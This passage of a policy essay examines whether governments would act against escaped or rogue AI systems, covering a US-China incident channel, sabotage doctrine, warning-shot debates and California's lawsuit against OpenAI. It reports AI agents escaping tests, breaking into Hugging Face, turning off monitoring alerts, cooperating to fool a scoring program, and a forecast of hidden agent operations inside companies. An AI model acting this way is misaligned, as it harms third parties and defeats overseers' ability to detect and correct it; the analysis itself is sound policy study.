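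| Set clear rules for escalating an alarm, and practise them | Partial. OpenAI has its 30-minute rule, and US agencies recommend written shutdown policies |
| Consider mandatory incident reports | Adopted in the EU and California, but not in US federal law |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Adopted in California for some employees of the largest developers |
| Prepare fast and flexible containment | Partial. OpenAI is building a tool to stop evaluations by type of task or agent |
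| Improve international coordination | Partial. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents |

Most of this progress concerns a developer and the models on its own servers. It might prevent or shorten an escape, but it would be less useful once an AI system was running on strangers' computers in a hundred countries, when the international agreements would matter most.

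### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that the two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

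They went further at a summit in Washington that September, agreeing to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two countries also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

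On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. However, ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

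Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, shortly after the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

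The promise about military decisions could help in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, although it doesn't directly cover an escaped AI system. A person who has to approve a counterattack has a chance to ask whether the other country was responsible.

The incident channel is more relevant, but the governments have published few details. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a clear threshold for alerts, officials could argue for days about whether an incident was serious enough to report. OpenAI's staff misjudged an alert in June even though they could inspect the agents directly.

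Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow agenda. It gives the example of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea.

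That example also shows how fragile such arrangements are. In August 2022, China cancelled the maritime meetings to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they didn't resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A similar dispute might shut down an AI incident channel, and a large cyberattack from an unknown source could easily start such a dispute.

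### Whether to cooperate or deter

Threats of retaliation may not deter a rogue AI the way they can deter a government, which has something to lose and can choose to stop. If the United States bombed a data centre in China where the AI was running, it would be attacking another victim of the AI. The two countries would do better to share what they knew and clean up their networks together, since the AI could spread back from either country to the other.

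The same cooperation could be a serious mistake if China had launched the attack, because American officials would be telling the attacker which defences had failed. They might also hold back forces they needed. Even against a rogue AI, the players in RAND's exercise wanted a way to deter other countries from exploiting the crisis.

A message through the incident channel might help officials decide which situation they were in. Suppose they think there is a 75% chance that China is responsible and a 25% chance that a rogue AI is. China then sends a message saying that it is under attack too. An innocent China might do this 95% of the time, but a guilty one might do it 80% of the time. The odds of a rogue AI become:

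(25 ÷ 75) × (95 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.40, which is a chance of about 28%

The message barely changes anything, because a guilty government would probably send it as well. Now suppose that China also hands over a captured copy of the AI and records that American experts can check. If an innocent China would do this 60% of the time, and a guilty one could produce a convincing fake only 10% of the time, the odds become:

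(25 ÷ 75) × (60 ÷ 10) = 2, which is a chance of about 67%

The percentages are invented, but they show why the channel needs to carry evidence as well as warnings. Sharing evidence would be difficult because it could reveal how a country monitors its networks, and a captured copy of the AI system would also be a working hacking tool. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what to share and who could examine it.

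A government could also launch an attack and then claim that one of its models had escaped. Players in RAND's exercise wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack for a similar reason. The developer's records would be the best evidence, but the accused government might withhold them or alter them before release.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Some strategists would rather stop a dangerous AI while a rival country is still building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that countries can discourage each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

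Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a rival's AI project threatens every other country, because the rival could dominate them if it keeps control of a vastly superior AI, and the AI could harm them all if the rival loses control. Other countries therefore have a reason to interfere. They could secretly corrupt the model's training, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or, in the extreme case, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage would be relatively easy and that the threat of it already exists.

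The main objection to sabotage is that it could start a war. A country whose data centre has just exploded can't be sure that the attacker will stop there. Even a secret cyberattack could start one, and a country might also blame a rival for an ordinary accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, warns that countries that distrust each other could easily mistake AI-related cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

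Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need care, so they want countries to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. These steps would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. But the United States and China haven't published a threshold for warning each other, and agreeing on one for sabotage would be much harder.

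Suppose a government believes that a rival's project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that sabotage would cut this to 5%. If the sabotage has more than a 5% chance of starting an equally terrible war, it makes the world more dangerous. The government would be guessing at these numbers, and its intelligence about the project might be wrong.

Sabotage also works best before an AI escapes, while the AI still depends on a few known buildings. The threat of sabotage could encourage a country to hide its project or spread it over many sites, which would make the AI harder to shut down if something went wrong.

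In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster however AI develops, partly by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A country with working backups has more time to find out who is attacking it before it has to choose between cooperation and retaliation, though this strategy wouldn't stop a rival from building a dangerous system.

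## Would governments accept the cost of acting?

A government could know that an AI system is dangerous, have the legal power to stop it and have a method that works, and still decide that stopping it would cost too much. The case for expecting governments to act anyway rests on four premises:

1. A clear incident would convince officials that the danger is real.
2. The harm of waiting would then look larger than the harm of acting.
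3. Rivals wouldn't gain enough from a shutdown to deter it.
4. The action would last long enough to matter.

AI safety researchers usually debate this in terms of *warning shots*, limited incidents that reveal a danger before it causes greater harm. Much of that debate dates from 2022, when nobody had seen AI agents break into a company on their own.

### Would an incident convince officials?

No deaths have been conclusively linked to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but American regulation afterwards made new plants too expensive to build. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022) uses this history to argue that governments would restrict AI research after an AI disaster. People can blame and punish a company for a man-made disaster, but not for a natural one.

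The accident explains only part of that history. American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before it, because building costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares drew the opposite lesson from Covid-19. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had advised people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He looked at whether governments had banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it. They hadn't, and the United States was still funding some of it, even though the pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and Soares thought that only a handful of researchers had any stake in continuing the work. He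 reasoned that governments would therefore also fail to act on AI, where companies have far more money at stake and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that Covid is a single example, and that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one. He put the chance of a sane response to AI at perhaps 10%. Other readers pointed out that the Y2K bug was fixed, and that the Nunn-Lugar programme helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

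That answer makes sense if governments have to make advanced AI permanently safe, but switching off one dangerous system is a much smaller task and closer to things they have done before.

The Covid comparison has two other weaknesses. First, officials had no proven culprit, because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory, whereas OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Second, the US government did eventually act on gain-of-function research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments of this kind in China and other countries with poor oversight, and to suspend those they were funding in the United States. But the order came five years after the pandemic began, and such a delay would be far too long for an AI system that spreads in days.

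A warning shot is also easy to explain away, because it does limited damage by definition. Sceptics can call it a bug that the developer has fixed. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, argued that even the developer might explain one away. He imagined a company that relies on its models for most of its research and catches one trying to escape. Some employees would want to stop using the model, but others would say it was one strange case and that competitors would carry on regardless. Shlegeris thought the company might well keep using the model.

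OpenAI's response in July was more cautious than that, but not as much as one might hope. It shelved the prototype behind most of the attack, but there is no sign that it withdrew GPT-5.6 Sol, which a few of the agents used. It also released the more capable GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after admitting the attack.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that incidents mainly persuade people who have already worked out what such an incident would mean. She had herself thought about AI for years before a talking computer convinced her that the danger was close. She believes several earlier warning shots failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. If she is right, officials who decide in advance which events would justify a shutdown are more likely to act.

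### Would waiting look worse than acting?

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert described what he called *sleepwalk bias*, a tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a revolution. Schubert suggested that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because people often state a warning ("this will happen unless we act") as if it were a prediction.

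Governments don't always act soon enough to prevent serious harm, as with climate change and the collapse of major fisheries. Schubert accepted that people sometimes fail to prevent disasters, especially when they don't see them in time or can't do much about them. Both could be true of an AI system that hides or spreads quickly.

Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) applies the optimistic view to AI. Barnett expected substantial regulation by default and urged campaigners to focus on making it well targeted. The European Union and several American states now regulate the largest developers, which partly supports his prediction. But US officials still depend on voluntary testing and on laws written for other purposes.

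In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful than Soares, but only on some points. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly and effectively governments would respond if an AI developer secretly tried to take over the world. He also thought ordinary political persuasion was more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky thought humanity was to survive.

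However, Christiano didn't expect a strong consensus about the danger until AI systems already posed a serious risk of catastrophe each year. In 2019 he had put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about 50%, and Covid made him less confident. His optimism is also mainly about governments defending their power against a company. Governments have long experience with human rivals, and might be slower to see a program on other people's servers as a similar threat.

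Officials also have personal reasons to wait. Suppose that turning off a popular model for two weeks would cost the economy $2 billion and prevent any attack by that model, and that an attack would cost $50 billion. The shutdown would benefit the country if the chance of an attack without it were above 2 ÷ 50, or 4%.

A minister might expect voters to blame her for the whole cost of the shutdown but for only a fifth of the damage from an attack, because they would mostly blame the developer. She would then act only if the chance of an attack was above 2 ÷ (0.2 × 50), or 20%. If the chance was between 4% and 20%, she would wait even though the country would be better off if she acted.

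Officials might be more willing to act if they had received a written warning that would later become public. In this example, which uses invented figures, voters might then blame the minister for half of the damage, and her threshold for acting would fall to 8%.

### Would rivals gain too much?

David Sacks made the main objection in June 2026, after the government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Trump's strategy had been to win a race against other countries by encouraging innovation, and Sacks warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, since a company is worth less if officials can delay its best products.

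Past bans give this objection some support. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Kaj Sotala recalled research in which Anders Sandberg found that things are easy to ban when nobody badly wants them. Chemical weapons aren't very effective in modern war, and manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. AI, by contrast, is useful and makes a lot of money.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for restricting something that governments do want. They spread slowly, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep them from other countries and could put pressure on their allies. The United States and China might likewise both want to stop AI systems that escape. But companies can profit from running AI systems, which gives them a reason to lobby for wider access that they don't have with nuclear warheads.

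The objection is much weaker against a short shutdown. The June order kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, while Anthropic could continue developing its next model. If a government instead stopped all development at a company four months (about 120 days) ahead of its rivals, and the rivals kept working, an 18-day stop would use up 15% of that lead and a four-month stop would use up all of it.

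The size of the American lead is uncertain. Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity, but the AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models were still months behind. If Chinese models have caught up, an American shutdown gives up less of a lead, but it also does less to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. A shutdown would still make sense if the danger came from the American system itself, because escaped agents are no less dangerous when a Chinese company has similar ones.

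### Would the action last?

The restrictions of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. The response to Covid also faded. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was gone by the time a different version of the plan became law. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay blamed this mostly on a lack of public pressure.

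The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 lasted much longer, because Congress created a new department with its own staff and budget. An order like Lutnick's depends on one minister's continued attention. But a new law may come too late. Another participant said campaigners usually expect major legislation to take 6 to 10 years.

A law also needs people to carry it out. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA much of the work of preparing for shutdowns, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

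Rules that last can also be bad. Critics of *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* worried that Congress might accidentally ban useful safety work, or that researchers would start treating safety as paperwork.

How long a shutdown needs to last depends on the danger. Eighteen days was enough for Anthropic to train a new filter against one bypass. Removing a self-copying system from thousands of computers would probably take months, and officials would face growing pressure to turn services back on before the work was finished.

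### June and July 2026

In 2022 researchers disagreed about whether a warning shot would happen at all. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Thomas Larsen put the chance below 10%, while the forecaster Eli Lifland put it at 75%. Lifland also gave a 50% chance that safety researchers would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get it carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then make the difference between doom and a good future. Multiplied together, his four estimates give about a 0.7% chance of saving humanity this way, which is much harder than getting a government to stop one system.

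The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest warning shot so far. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* described it that way, and so did OpenAI. It followed the order against Anthropic by about a month, so the same administration dealt with both:

| | June: Anthropic's models | July: OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards | Agents broke into another company |
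| Known damage | None | Stolen credentials and code, and access to five customer datasets |
| State of the system when officials learned of it | On sale worldwide | OpenAI had stopped the test |
| First federal response | A binding order three days after release | Briefings and monitoring |
| Later federal response | Daily talks, then an end to the order after 18 days | Meetings with companies, then voluntary guidance in October |

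No federal agency is publicly known to have given OpenAI a binding order after the break-in. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and monitored the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

So the government responded more forcefully to possible misuse than to an actual attack. If the size of an incident convinced officials to act, the attack should have drawn the stronger response.

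### Why July brought no order

One explanation is that OpenAI had already ended the danger. By the time anyone in Washington could have known who was responsible, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week and OpenAI had stopped the test. The prototype wasn't on sale, so officials couldn't have protected anyone by taking it off the market.

This explains why the government did not order an emergency shutdown. But it could still have tried to make OpenAI suspend all hacking tests until inspectors had checked its network, or preserve its records for an outside investigation.

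Another explanation is that the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found this designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The June order raised suspicions that the dispute had played a part, but allies of the administration denied this.

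Hostility toward Anthropic can't fully explain the government's action, because two weeks later the government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and it had no comparable dispute with OpenAI. But it sent OpenAI a request, while it sent Anthropic an order and threatened criminal penalties. The dispute may have affected how harshly officials acted more than whether they acted. Sacks says Anthropic received an order because it had already refused a polite request.

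Officials may also fear foreign attackers more than uncontrolled software. Lutnick's order was about foreign users, but this is weak evidence because he was using export law and would have had to write about foreigners whatever his real concern was. There is better evidence in the White House's reported suspicion that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos, though that report comes from one anonymous source.

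Which laws officials can use may matter more than it seems. In June, they could stretch export controls to cover a product with foreign customers. Those controls had little to do with the July incident, in which the agents attacked one American company from inside another.

By July the administration had also seen how unpopular such an order could be. Security experts, investors and Sacks himself had criticised the June restrictions. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the week of the announcement to argue for a fast rollout of the company's latest model.

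The evidence best supports a combination of the first explanation and the legal one. In June officials had a product to withdraw and a law they could use, but in July they had neither. If that is right, the government might do much more about an escaped system that was still running when officials heard of it. But if the system belonged to an American company and had hurt nobody, officials would again have to find a law to use, and the company would probably tell them it had the problem under control.

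### Pressure from employees and Congress

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories did not specify when anyone should use those tools.

In reply to Soares, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah said they expected a warning shot to matter mainly through its effect on AI companies and researchers, and less through government action. The letter is some evidence for their view. In 2022 a prediction market gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The letter suggests that this was too low, although some of the signers were probably worried before July.

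Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Their support could make it politically easier for governments to act, since a minister who restricts an industry at its own request faces less opposition. It is less reassuring in an emergency, when one company would lose its main product while its competitors kept theirs.

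Members of Congress reacted within days, but mostly by introducing bills. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, Reuters describes a bill from six House members of both parties that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had already proposed requiring the National Security Agency to test models before release, and said the break-in showed why this was necessary. None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December.

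Warner's proposal, like the review in Trump's June order, was tied to a release, so it wouldn't have covered the July tests. Audits that covered a company's internal network, where the agents found their way out, might have helped more.

### California's lawsuit

The states went further than the federal government. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of 15 states, according to City & State PA (2026), in demanding answers from OpenAI. His office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* accuses the company of releasing an experimental model without adequate safeguards. That isn't quite right, because the model escaped from a test, and the difference matters for writing a law that would cover it.

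California opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, 71 days after the company's announcement. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

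Bonta's two main claims are that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that its conduct is a *public nuisance*, a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. California courts have accepted a public nuisance claim before, against companies that promoted lead paint. But lead paint was still in people's homes, while OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the problems behind the July attack.

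Bonta can reply by citing more recent events. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI disclosed another problem in early October, when it found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. An OpenAI spokesman said that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July.

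California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The court orders Bonta is seeking matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. That could become the first binding order to result from the July attack. But Bonta filed the case 118 days after OpenAI's announcement, and a judgment could take years. A lawsuit like this might make a developer more careful before the next incident, but it is too slow to stop one in progress.

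The lawsuit also makes it harder to excuse federal inaction by saying that no suitable law existed. The state's own AI law didn't cover the attack, so Bonta used older, more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission can similarly act against companies that deceive the public.

### What voters would accept

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

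The survey is weak evidence of support for a shutdown, because it came before the events of 2026 and didn't ask people whether they would give up a service they use every day. More than a billion people now use AI, and many of them would notice within minutes if a popular model disappeared. Pandemic preparedness presumably had plenty of supporters too, but Congress could drop its funding because few of them pressed for it.

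An attack that cut off power or closed hospitals would probably make voters more willing to accept the cost. One critic of Soares listed conditions that make governments more likely to act, including danger to the decision-makers, sudden harm, a simple story and a ready response. The July attack was sudden and made a simple story, but it didn't threaten any politician, and no response was ready.

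### Whether there will be another warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July attack, thinks it may be the last warning people get. She found hundreds of agents working together, some giving up their own chance of success to help the group, when she had expected to find a few that had escaped separately. She felt the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to an AI takeover.

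Cotra worries that the next group of agents could be much harder to catch. In July the agents were trying to fool an automated scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. She expects the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. They could then interfere with the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the operation, and the company might conceal what it found.

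"More than halfway" is a personal judgement, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. A hidden group of agents would still need the company's chips and electricity, and would have to go unnoticed while staff replaced models and rebuilt servers. Some agents will probably be clumsy enough to get caught, as happened on the German wiki where volunteers began deleting agents' messages in June.

But those later discoveries haven't led to a federal order either. If governments are waiting for an incident that nobody can explain away, that incident may have to cause serious harm.
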